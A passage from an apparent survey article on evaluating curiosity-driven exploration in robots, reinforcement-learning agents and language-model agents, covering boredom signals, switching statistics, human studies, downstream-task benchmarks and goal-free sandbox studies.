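For their main experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite, and it set numbers for the direction, strength or depth of each movement. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot wasn't programmed with the information that biting works only on a toy within reach, or that it has to face a toy to detect that the toy is swinging.

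The researchers logged three things throughout the run:

- the share of the last 100 actions that involved biting, bashing or only looking
- the share of time that the robot faced the toy it could bite, the toy it could bash, or neither
- how often a bite or a bash succeeded

A peak in one of these curves means that the robot was concentrating on something. The combination of peaks shows what it was. One run went through these stages:

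| Main activity | Where the robot looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All actions about equally | Mostly at no object | Hardly any successful bites or bashes |
| Looking around | In many directions | It practised moving its head |
| Biting | In no particular direction | It mostly bit at nothing |
| Bashing | In no particular direction | It couldn't see the effect of its bashes |
| Looking | Around one object | It learned when the object leaves its view |
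| Biting, in two separate periods | At the toy it could bite | Frequent successful bites |
| Bashing | At the toy it could bash | Frequent successful bashes |

Oudeyer and colleagues define a new stage as the first time a particular combination of peaks occurs. An evaluator can therefore count stages, although the count depends on how high and wide a bump must be to qualify as a peak.

A run with the real robot took nearly a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the playground on them and ran the method 200 times in that model. In 34% of the runs, the robot began by looking around, then bit and bashed aimlessly before directing those actions at the right toy. Every run included a period of frequent successful bites, and 78% included one of frequent successful bashes. Some runs took a different course, such as bashing before biting.

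Nobody programmed this order, but the design of the robot's body favoured it. Looking takes two settings, biting three and bashing four, and the robot tended to start with movements that have few settings and switch later to those with more. The order is therefore good evidence that the robot left activities as its progress on them dwindled, but weaker evidence that a robot would find a sensible order in a world where the easy activities are not also the simplest to control.

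### A model that gets bored

*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) defines boredom using two models of the same world. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The meta-model predicts it from the current state alone, using what the agent usually does there. The gap between the two predictions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how much knowing the action improves the prediction. Boredom is the process of training the meta-model to close this gap, and the agent's reward is the amount by which each round of training closes it.

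For example, an agent might reach a fork in a corridor where its forward model predicts exactly where each turn leads. At first the meta-model gives each turn a probability of 1/2, so the gap for a left turn is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The agent goes left a few times, and training raises the meta-model's probability for left to 0.8. The gap falls to 0.32 bits, and the agent earns the difference, 0.68 bits. Raising the probability to 0.95 earns only another 0.25 bits, after which at most 0.07 bits can still be earned from left turns.

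Now a right turn has a probability of 0.05 and a gap of 4.3 bits. If training raises that probability to 0.2, the agent earns 2 bits, so it has a reason to change its habits as soon as they become predictable. Constant alternation also soon stops earning reward, because the meta-model settles at 1/2 for each turn and stops improving.

Yu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square landscape with a valley that pulls the agent in and hills that push it away. The agent acted for 30,000 steps without external reward. Its forward model then trained for another 30,000 steps on the data the agent had collected. The researchers scored the model on a separately generated set of evenly spread states and actions. They ran each version 128 times.

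| Version | Source of the reward | Final model error |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | How far the gap closed | 1.24% |
| Learning progress | Fall in the forward model's error | 1.29% |
| Borrowed rewards | Rewards that the boredom agent had received at the same time step | 1.30% |
| Noise | Random numbers averaging zero | 1.63% |
| Random actions | None | 22.15% |

A model trained directly on evenly spread data had an error of 0.84%. The boredom agent came closest to that, and its lead over the learning-progress agent is statistically clear. (Yu and colleagues label the second version "predictive error-driven", but its formula rewards a fall in error.)

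However, the lead is only 0.05 percentage points. The agent with borrowed rewards did almost as well, although its rewards were unrelated to what it had just done. Even pure noise removed most of the error. The agent that acted randomly did so badly because it got stuck in the valley, and almost anything that made it push steadily in one direction would probably have got it out. The experiment shows that boredom can work as a reward, but gives little evidence of how much boredom adds. It also doesn't test resistance to randomness, since the landscape had none.

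Visit counts would not have shown even this small difference, because the first three agents in the table covered a 50-by-50 grid of positions equally well.

### Newer versions of the signal

Recent work mostly changes how the agent estimates its progress. For example, Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 method from the previous section estimates in advance how far errors can fall instead of measuring whether they do.

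Another change is to count progress that doesn't show in performance yet. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people choose goals partly by the progress they can infer from knowing their own actions and the environment. For instance, someone who needs three keys to open a door and has found two is closer to succeeding, even though every attempt to open it has failed. A program that tracks only the success rate would record no progress and switch to another task with one key left to find.

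Schöfer and colleagues modelled the push to change activity more directly, with three groups of 75 simulated neurons. The first group represents engagement and suppresses the second, which represents boredom. The second group activates the third, which raises engagement again. When the researchers weakened the input to the first group, boredom rose and the loop restored engagement, as intended. But the input was artificial and the loop didn't control an agent, so the researchers haven't yet shown that such a signal leads to wider exploration.

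### Counting switches

An evaluator who can't see inside an agent can still label what it does at each step and study the sequence of labels. Here are two agents with ten steps each:

AAAABBBBCC

ABABABABAB

Several simple statistics describe such a sequence. A bout is an unbroken stretch of one activity.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | AAAABBBBCC | ABABABABAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct activities | Number of different labels | 3 | 2 |
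| Switches | Number of times the label changes | 2 | 9 |
| Switch rate | Switches ÷ (steps − 1) | 0.22 | 1 |
| Mean bout length | Steps ÷ number of bouts | 3.3 | 1 |
| Entropy over activities | −Σ p ln p, where p is each activity's share of steps | 1.05 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Effective number of activities | Exponential of the entropy | 2.9 | 2 |
| Return rate | Share of switches that lead back to an earlier activity | 0 | 0.89 |
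| Overlap between halves | Activities in both halves ÷ activities in either | 0.33 | 1 |

The second agent switches at every opportunity but does fewer different things than the first. It has a high return rate, with eight of its nine switches taking it back to something it had already done. Ranking the two agents' breadth of interests by how often they switch would therefore put them in the wrong order.

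The formula in the last row is the one Matusch and colleagues used to compare agents with human players. When a run consists of separate episodes, an evaluator can apply it to each pair of consecutive episodes, and can count places instead of activities. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports this overlap alongside coverage for three agents in a maze. The results illustrate the measure but don't describe free exploration, because the agents had trained on an external reward for reaching a goal.

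| Agent | Share of maze covered | Overlap between consecutive episodes |
|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| TrMRL | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| ECET | 0.25 | 0.94 |

TrMRL covered more of the maze than ECET but revisited the same areas in every episode, which coverage alone would not have shown. Overlap between consecutive episodes can also be misleading. An agent that alternates between two rooms from one episode to the next has zero overlap, even though it only ever sees those two rooms.

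An evaluator can't tell from any of these statistics why an agent switched. An agent that changes activity with a probability of 0.1 at every step has bouts that last ten steps on average, so it could be mistaken for one that gets bored after ten steps. To identify boredom, an evaluator has to check whether switches become more likely when learning slows down. Two studies of people have checked this.

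### When people switch of their own accord

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) showed 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. The second family also varied in a feature that didn't matter. In the third, the answer depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, people chose which family to work on in each of 250 further trials. About half had no goal beyond finishing, while the others were told to learn as much as possible and that a test would follow.

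| Share of free trials | One feature | One feature plus a distraction | Two features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning goal | 33% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Told to learn | 21% | 19% | 23% | 37% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn. The effective number of activities is 3.9 in both rows, so an evaluator who looked only at the entropy of these shares would see almost no difference. Entropy doesn't depend on which activities got most of the time.

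Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices with a formula for how attractive an activity is:

attractiveness = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × learning progress

The success rate covers the last 15 trials of that activity, and learning progress is the change in success rate between the first and second parts of those trials. The weights w₁ and w₂ are fitted to each person. A negative w₁ means the person prefers activities they often get wrong, and a positive w₂ means they prefer activities they are getting better at. For more than 70% of people, the formula with both terms predicted choices better than either term alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

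Of the people who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. The second group drifted towards the random family after about 80 trials. This fits the theory that attention to progress protects a learner from hopeless activities. But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups, and fast learners have more progress to follow, so some of the difference may arise because learning fast leads people to follow progress. The progress measure is also rough, because if the two parts of the 15 trials are about equal in length, guessing alone will typically make their success rates differ by some 20 percentage points.

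In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) looked separately at when people leave an activity and what they choose next. Their 55 participants guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch among three characters at any time. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a fairly stable centre. Another's were close to a centre that moved often, and the third's were in between. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what each person could have learned so far, and defined learning progress as the previous prediction error minus the current one.

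People were more likely to leave when progress was low. An increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of leaving by about 12%. The current character's novelty had no clear effect on leaving, but novelty strongly affected which character people chose next. An increase of one standard deviation in relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, while the same increase in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3. Novelty affected these choices less as the game went on.

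So a single "boredom" score would mix two decisions that depend on different factors. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), a follow-up with 102 children, used a similar hiding game and again points to both factors.

Poli and colleagues excluded four people who never switched. That makes sense in a study of switching, but a comparison of how broadly agents explore has to keep such cases, because an agent that never leaves its first activity explores the most narrowly.

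### Where does one activity end and another begin?

Every statistic in this section depends on how activities are labeled. If A means fetching a stone and B means laying it on a wall, an agent with the sequence ABABABABAB switched activities nine times. If both count as building a wall, it never switched. Both labelings are valid, and the choice between them can change how agents rank as easily as the choice of state abstraction can in a visit count.

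In the human studies, the experimenters avoided the problem by offering a fixed menu, so each click was a choice of activity. Oudeyer and colleagues let the robot set its own boundaries. In the experiment with the toy and the sounds, it made its first split at a frequency of 0.35, very close to the 0.34 at which the toy's behaviour changed from one kind to another. But the researchers warn that the method produces many regions that people can't easily interpret. For the playground experiment, they went back to their own categories of looking, biting and bashing.

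The length of the time window also matters. The playground curves averaged over 100 actions, so a robot that strictly alternated between biting and bashing would have produced two flat lines at 50%, with no peaks or stages. An evaluator can reduce these risks by calculating the statistics with both narrow and broad labels and with more than one window. If changing the labels reverses the ranking of two agents, the ranking reflects the choice of labels more than the agents' behavior.

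### Why did the agent leave?

An agent that switches activities whenever its learning progress reaches zero might fail at all twenty activities it tries and still produce the same switching statistics as an agent that mastered all twenty. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the agent's level of error as well as how fast that error changes.

An effect of progress on leaving can have more than one explanation. In the hedge game, progress was low whenever the latest guess was worse than the one before. People who left at such moments may have noticed that they had stopped learning, or they may have disliked making a bad guess. Averaging progress over more guesses would help separate these explanations, but people took only about 74 turns in the whole game.

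An agent that forgets can also earn repeated rewards for relearning the same thing. If it reduces its error on one activity from 0.24 to 0.14, then leaves and forgets enough for the error to return to 0.24, it can earn the same 0.10 of progress when it comes back. With two such activities, it could alternate forever, earning a steady reward without lasting improvement. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent this kind of forgetting. An evaluator can also count progress only when the error falls below its previous low, although this gives no credit for recovering a lost skill. Ten and colleagues left both forgetting and the effort of switching out of their model of people's choices.

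An agent stuck in a loop can also appear to have renewed interest. The language-model agent that kept rereading the same files had a high return rate, but it found the same text each time. With such an agent there may be no prediction error to record, so the evaluator has only the switches and whatever the agent wrote about them.

Changing the activity is a more direct test than studying the log. The evaluator could add something new to an activity the agent has abandoned, let the agent encounter the change, and see how the agent responds.

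| Reason for leaving | Error before leaving | Likely response to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered the activity | Low and steady | Returns if there is something new to learn |
| Gave up | High and steady | Returns if the activity has become easier |
| Caught in a loop | No consistent pattern | Carries on in the same order |
| Switches at random | No consistent pattern | Stays no longer than before |

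## Can later tasks test what free exploration achieved?

An evaluator can also test an agent after it has explored. In this two-phase design, the agent first explores without external reward, then attempts scored downstream tasks that it knew nothing about while exploring. If it does better than a similar agent that skipped the first phase, the exploration was useful for those tasks. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the phases to childhood, when curiosity guides most learning, and adulthood, when people use what they learned.

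The result depends on what the agent keeps from the first phase. Suppose a robot spends a night exploring a kitchen and has to fetch a cup in the morning. It could keep any of these:

- its policy, such as a habit of pulling handles
- a model of the world, which predicts what is behind each handle and lets the robot rehearse before it moves
- the data it collected, from which a new learner can start
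- written notes, such as "cups are in the second drawer"

In the bottleneck mazes from the section on counting visits, some agents had visited many regions by the end of training, but their final policies stayed in one. Such an agent would do well in a test that reuses its data but badly in one that reuses its policy.

### From URLB to learned world models

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to compare eight intrinsic rewards under equal conditions. The benchmark has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each, such as running or reaching a corner. The agent explores for 2 million steps, then trains on one task's reward for 100,000 steps. It keeps its networks, including the policy, but not the data it collected while exploring. Its score is a percentage of what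 a standard algorithm achieves after 2 million steps with the task's reward.

The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. When agents received joint positions and similar readings instead of images, starting from an untrained network worked about as well as starting from most of the pre-trained ones. In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer brought no improvement or made the later result worse. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. It may be partly due to what the agent kept from exploration, since exploring for longer always adds data but can leave a policy that is less useful for the task.

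Researchers still use this kind of test. In 2026, Pratticò and colleagues compared learning curves for a standard algorithm that started from different pre-trained policies. But a larger comparison has superseded the benchmark. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, which learns a model of the world and trains inside it. The task's reward trains a separate part of the agent and does not affect where it explores.

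On 25 control tasks from the suite that URLB draws on, many of the methods did as well as an agent trained for the task, before practicing it at all. Tasks like these can no longer show which of the better explorers is best. The same test was much harder in Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, where the best method reached 51%.

In a further test, the agents kept only the model and the data, and a new policy had 500,000 steps to learn Craftax. The new policy scored 15.8 after exploration with Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. An agent that started from nothing scored 5.9 in the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8.

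The ranking of the rewards changed with the environment. Many entropy and skill-learning methods beat random exploration on the control tasks but not in Craftax, where a plain prediction-error reward did very well. The results also depended on the training after exploration. More practice inside the learned model made the Craftax policies worse at adapting to the real game, even though the exploration was the same.

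### Objects on a table

URLB's tasks mostly test how well an agent controls its body. *OPEn* (Gan, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) was designed to test what an agent had learned about objects. Its agent is a ball that rolls around a walled table with light cubes, heavy cubes and a ramp. The agent has up to 2 million interactions in randomly arranged sandboxes, with no task. It leaves a sandbox once its model predicts events there well and moves to the one its model predicts worst, a procedure much like the boredom signals in the previous section.

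The agent then trains for 1 million interactions on each of four tasks, keeping the part of its network that processes images. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the agent solves a puzzle in fewer actions.

| How the agent learned | Hit a ball | Choose the better ball | Avoid a deadly area | Use a ramp to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free exploration | 0.509 | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.113 |
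| Explored with RND | 0.470 | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.106 |
| Explored at random | 0.149 | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.045 |
| Rewarded for changing its surroundings | 0.532 | 0.386 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| Two of the researchers | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.453 | 0.363 |

The best explorer narrowly beat the agent with no free exploration on all four tasks. With only three runs per method, its lead on the ramp task is well within the variation between runs. The random explorer used the same method to learn from images as the best explorer, so its low scores are clearer evidence that the data an agent collects can affect later learning, and can even harm it. In 2023, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* still said that these agents had not comprehensively solved OPEn.

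The REAL competition (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) used a simulated robot arm with a table, a shelf and up to three objects. Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-2019*, report that the first edition attracted 75 subscribers and six finalists and proved very hard. The robot explores for 15 million steps, or almost 21 hours of simulated time. It then has to recreate 50 arrangements of the objects, with 50 seconds for each. An object scores

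e^(−cd)

where d is its final distance from the target and c is set so that an object 10 cm away scores 0.25. An object 5 cm away scores 0.5, and one 20 cm away scores 0.06.

In *REAL-X*, Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) built the first robots to do better than chance. Each robot stores its actions along with what it saw before and after each one. When given a goal, it searches for a chain of stored actions that leads there. With one object, different versions scored 0.139 to 0.234, while random actions scored 0.021 to 0.038. The best score is roughly what a robot would get if the object always ended up about 10 cm from its target.

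These experiments also show that a second-phase score is hard to attribute to exploration, because a low score can mean that the agent explored badly or that it made poor use of good experience. One version of the robot used a hand-set threshold for when two object positions count as the same in its search. Changing the threshold moved the score between 0.040 and 0.212, even though the robot explored in the same way. Making the robot prefer actions that it expected to move something, instead of exploring at random, raised the score only from 0.222 to 0.234 in one condition and from 0.139 to 0.149 in another.

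The competition was still running in 2022, when ICDL, a conference on development and learning, invited entries on its *REAL Competition* page. Keller and colleagues recently used a simulated kitchen for a similar purpose. An arm explores around a kettle and then has to operate a light switch and a sliding cabinet.

### Carrying a way of exploring into new places

In all of these tests, the agent explores the environment, or the kind of environment, in which it later works. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, asked whether an agent can learn how to explore in one place and use this in another. Their reward is

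reward = 1 / (N(state) + N(change))

where the counts N are how often the agent has met the new state and how often it has seen this kind of change. If the agent picks up a key for the first time and ends up in a state it has met four times, it earns 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. If it takes a step of a kind it has seen 200 times into an equally familiar state, it earns 1/204, or about 0.005. The agent therefore learns to look for keys, doors and boxes. The counts reset at random moments so that the reward never fades completely.

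The agent trained in three MiniGrid mazes without external reward and then entered ten mazes, seven of them new. Its exploration policy stayed fixed, while a second policy learned the task and gradually took over. Before the second policy had learned anything, the researchers counted the agent's different interactions and how often it happened to reach the goal. On average, it did better on both measures than agents trained on visit counts, prediction error or RND. After training in one simulated apartment, it visited more than twice as many places in seven unfamiliar apartments as any of the other agents did.

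The agents trained on prediction error and RND did worse when they started with the earlier policy than when they started from scratch, except in the easiest mazes. Parisi and colleagues explain that the mazes were so predictable that these rewards ran out before the agents had learned to explore. The result shows that these agents had no lasting habit of exploring, but not that their rewards work badly while the agents are still learning about a maze.

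*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) takes this idea much further. Its agent, ULEE, trains on goals that a second agent looks for, selected to be neither too easy nor too hard for ULEE after several attempts. The resulting policy can adapt from one episode to the next without further training. The hidden test consists of 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects in small grid worlds. Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals as random actions or DIAYN, the skill-learning method, but in two of the three sets of worlds it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

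### Scoring by a reward the agent never saw

Some environments already keep a score, so an evaluator can measure exploration there without a second phase. The evaluator withholds the score from the agent and reads it afterwards. This score is called coincidental reward because the agent earns points only when its exploration happens to produce them. Burda and colleagues used this method to show that agents driven only by curiosity beat random play in most Atari games.

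In Breakout, the player earns points by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent that seeks prediction error keeps hitting them and so scores points. It also tries to stay alive, because running out of lives restores the full wall, which it has seen many times. Similarly, in Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels without any reward for progress. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at leading players forward by always giving them something new.

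The test needs to hide the end of each episode from the agent. Most games signal when an episode has ended, and this signal alone can reveal much of the score. In Breakout, an agent that receives one point for every moment it stays alive will score highly without any curiosity. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal, so that dying was just another change in what the agent observed.

The researchers call the score just a proxy for exploration, and it is misleading when points and novelty don't coincide. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play, either because it explored inefficiently or because exploring earned few points there. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but its official score measured progress along a track, which curiosity does not specifically reward. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both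 paddles, the score was meaningless, so the researchers measured the length of the rallies instead, which grew until they crashed the game.

### Checkpoints for language-model agents

Researchers have also run two-phase tests on language-model agents, which can carry what they learned into the second phase as text. Cloos and colleagues, for instance, tested their agents' skills after thirty hours on the island. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines such a test with a direct measure of exploration, which makes it possible to check whether the measure predicts the test results.

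Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is

coverage = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

A program generates the checkpoints from the environment's internal state. It goes through the states an agent can reach and lists the locations, the objects, and the actions that work on them, such as opening a drawer. It then removes duplicates and filters the list by relevance. Another program scores each run by searching the log for matching text, so scoring doesn't require a language model as a judge. A location counts once the agent receives its description. An object counts when it appears after the agent interacts with or examines something, and an action counts when the agent successfully performs it.

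The researchers used three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (crafting items from recipes). Each agent had up to 100 steps to explore and then wrote a summary of what it had found. The agents had no task, but the researchers prompted them to explore systematically and understand the environment fully, so the test measures how well they explore on request.

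Ye and colleagues compared the summaries by giving them all to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and having it attempt the tasks. Without a summary, the model succeeded at 23.4% of the tasks on average.

| Agent that explored | Average coverage | Change in the small model's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
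| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks reduced coverage for both Qwen models. In one bedroom, an agent trained this way stopped after a single step without reaching any checkpoints, and wrote a summary of what households are generally like.

Across the seven agents, the correlation between coverage and the change in success is 0.94, calculated from the averages in the table. But this depends almost entirely on the last two rows. Among the five open models, the correlation is −0.63, and all of their summaries lowered success. With so few agents, I wouldn't read much into the negative number, but I see no sign in the data that a little more coverage helps when coverage is low. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues limited exploration to ten steps, the summaries made the small model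 worse, whichever agent had explored. A partial summary of a house may lower success if the model reading it trusts it too much.

The last two agents are also much stronger models than the rest, and they probably write better summaries. The table can't separate this advantage from their wider exploration.

The researchers' training experiment is better evidence because every agent starts from the same model, Qwen3-4B. They rewarded one version for completing tasks and another for coverage, and trained a third on a mixture of both, with five task attempts for each exploration run. Each trained agent then attempted the tasks both without exploring first and after exploring on its own.

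| Training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring before a task helped only the agents trained to explore. Training the model only on coverage, with no reward for completing tasks, doubled its success even when it did not explore first. The agent trained on both coverage and task completion was the most robust when the researchers altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an action required or adding misleading lookalikes.

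One run shows how the notes can help. An agent with a thorough summary of a kitchen had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It knew the right cooling command and finished in seven steps. An agent with an empty exploration record eventually found the mug, but kept repeating the cooling command away from the fridge until its 100 steps ran out.

However, coverage isn't independent of the tasks. In ALFWorld, the checklist includes only task-relevant objects, so examining other objects doesn't raise an agent's coverage. Part of the link between coverage and later success is therefore built into the checklist. The checklist also counts only successful actions. In the bedroom, another agent learned that it could carry only one object at a time when its attempt to pick up a second one failed. Knowing this is useful for almost any chore, but it didn't add to the agent's coverage because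 a failed action doesn't match a checkpoint.

### Does the choice of tasks bring the reward back?

All these tests are open to the objection that they reintroduce an external reward by a side door. Cartoni and colleagues state the aim of their competition as a formula: find the robot settings that give the highest expected reward over the goals that might come up. For a fixed list of goals, this amounts to

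score = Σ w(g) × R(g)

where R(g) is the agent's reward on goal g and w(g) is how often the evaluator sets that goal. Anything the agent discovers that helps with none of the goals has a weight of zero. If an evaluator of the eight-room building sets ten tasks that all take place in the workshop, the agent that never left the workshop will win, and the other agent's knowledge of seven more rooms counts for nothing.

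The later tasks are hidden from the agent, but the designers know them and can adjust their methods to suit those tasks. For URLB, Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept those that performed best, presumably on the benchmark's own tasks.

The usual reply is to test on many varied tasks. Gan and colleagues wanted their set of four tasks to grow so that nobody could tailor a method to it, and wanted users to be judged partly on whether they had tailored theirs. They add that research on learning from unlabelled data has made great progress using the same kind of test.

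Using 100,000 tasks instead of four makes it harder to tailor a method to them and reduces the effect of luck. If an agent can solve 30% of all the tasks an evaluator might set, a test with ten tasks will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and a test with a thousand by about 1.4. But a larger sample only measures the same weighted sum more precisely. All of Pappalardo's 100,000 tasks come from one generator, with the same size of grid and the same kinds of objects and rules. An agent that had learned something these tasks never test would score no higher for it, even on a million of them.

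His results on another set of mazes show how much the mix of tasks can matter. He trained two versions of ULEE that differed in what counted as a goal. One version's goals specified how many of each kind of object were in the grid, while the other's specified an exact layout, including the agent's position. The table averages his published results over two groups of mazes.

| Agent | Four empty rooms | Seven mazes with locked doors |
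|---|---|---|
| ULEE, goals as object counts | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ULEE, goals as exact layouts | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| DIAYN, skills based on exact layouts | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.02 |

In the empty rooms, DIAYN ranks first and the object-count version of ULEE ranks last of the three trained agents, but this order is less certain because the results vary a lot between training runs. With the locked doors, the object-count version is far ahead and the others do about as well as random actions. Agents that practised reaching exact positions probably learned to walk to a given square, while the agent that practised changing objects learned to use keys. The mazes with locked doors revealed this difference, which testing in more empty rooms would not have done.

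The variety of tasks therefore matters more than their number, and someone still has to decide what counts as varied. The choice of tasks can't change the ranking if one agent's record could be used to reproduce another's, as in the comparison by Viteri and colleagues. Whoever has the first record can do at least as well on any task that depends only on what the agents found out. Where neither record can reproduce the other, as in most of the pairs they compared, the evaluator's choice of tasks can decide which agent ranks higher.

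## What do language-model agents do in a sandbox when given no task?

Evaluators can record what an agent chooses to do even if they set no later task. With language-model agents, they usually do this in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The agent gets a prompt such as "Do what you want", tools for reading and writing files, and somewhere to keep notes.

The evaluator then labels the kind of activity, either once for the whole run or once per turn. A turn is one reply from the model and the action it triggers.

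### Eighteen runs and three patterns

Szeider's 2025 study ran six models three times each: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet from Anthropic, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each run lasted ten cycles. The agents could keep notes and write to a human operator, but had no internet access and couldn't run code. Szeider assigned each run to one of three patterns.

| Pattern | What the agent did | Runs |
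|---|---|---|
| Systematic production | Set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles | All of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok |
| Methodological self-inquiry | Designed experiments on its own processing | One of Grok, some of Sonnet and Gemini |
| Recursive conceptualisation | Built theories about its own nature | All of Opus, one of Grok, the rest of Sonnet and Gemini |

The groups also differed in vocabulary, which Szeider treats as a marker of the pattern. Agents in the first group wrote about versions and requirements, those in the second about control conditions and predictions, and those in the third coined terms such as "memory topology".

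He calls the models that always showed one pattern deterministic, but three runs are weak evidence for that. A model that produces one pattern 70% of the time has a 34% chance of producing it in all three runs. The chance that three such models would all do so is only about 4%, so the models probably do differ from one another, even if they aren't deterministic.

Giving each run a single label also hides any breadth within it. In ten cycles, one philosophical agent covered the Ship of Theseus, Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules), Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a theory of consciousness, chaos theory, the perceptual worlds of animals and game theory. An evaluator would count seven topics but might count only one question, because the agent used all seven to ask what kind of thing it was. The operator also influenced the agent's path, which moved from Gödel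 to scientific theories after the operator objected to the comparison.

This sandbox contained little else to explore, which may have encouraged the philosophy. Nautilus describes a similar test in which Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness and related questions. But GPT-5 and o3 started projects in the same bare sandbox as Opus, so the lack of material can't be the whole explanation.

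In a later talk, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) takes no position on whether the models experience anything and asks instead whether their reports about themselves are reliable. The 2025 data give some reason to doubt that they are. All six models rated all 18 runs for signs of experience on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at only 0.23, and the same run could receive anything from 1 to 9. Evaluators therefore shouldn't measure an agent's curiosity or boredom by whether it says it is curious or bored.

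### The same small programs

Nachkov and colleagues required their agent, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, to propose a task at the start of every run, solve it and save a summary. When no user gave it a task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and programs to check for leap years, prime numbers, palindromes, perfect numbers and square numbers. The researchers note that these exercises are common in training data. They count as eight activities if each kind of program is its own category, but as only one if the category is slightly broader, such as beginners' programming exercises.

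The agent also repeated tasks because it sometimes failed to record that it had finished one, or recorded the result but not the task. It was then liable to propose the same task in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run but then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it.

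This makes it hard to say what a count of distinct tasks measures. Two agents with the same model but different note-taking habits could get very different counts. A high return rate (a switching statistic from the section on boredom) wouldn't show whether an agent preferred an old task or had no record of having done it. Nachkov and colleagues report their observations without counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

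Runs that each start from nothing can't test forgetting, but they show how varied a model's first choices are. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the blogger changkun repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude made Conway's Game of Life every time, and OpenAI's Codex made a to-do app. This evidence is informal and only concerns variety across runs. An agent that always starts with the same project might still go on to many others if the run continued.

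### Four folders of public-service records

An agent in an empty sandbox may look narrow only because there is nothing to find. For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) therefore built four sandboxes with real work in them. Each is a folder of synthetic records for one recurring job: allocating a city's participatory budget, planning hospital wards, assembling a college's course catalogue, or monitoring waterways. Each folder holds nine to eleven files, plus introductory ones such as a README.

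The researchers also planted unfinished work in the records, such as reviews awaiting a decision, missing data and shortfalls that an agent can find only by comparing two files. They call these decision levers, and the records show the right way to resolve each one. Nothing in a folder changes unless the agent changes it, so an agent that writes a report at turn 30 can't be reacting to a message that arrived at turn 29.

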